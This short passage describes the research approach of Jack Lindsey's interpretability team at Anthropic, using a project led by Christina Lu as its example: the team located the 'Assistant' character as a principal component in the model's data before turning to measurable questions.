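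Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses measurable tasks mainly to check a finding at the end, and is wary of letting them guide the research. One of its projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a language model is. After a month or two of trying things, the researchers found that the first principal component of their data seemed to represent it. They had postulated an internal feature using about the simplest tool available, without a benchmark directing them to it. Only then could they ask a measurable question, such as whether holding that component at a high value makes a model harder to manipulate.
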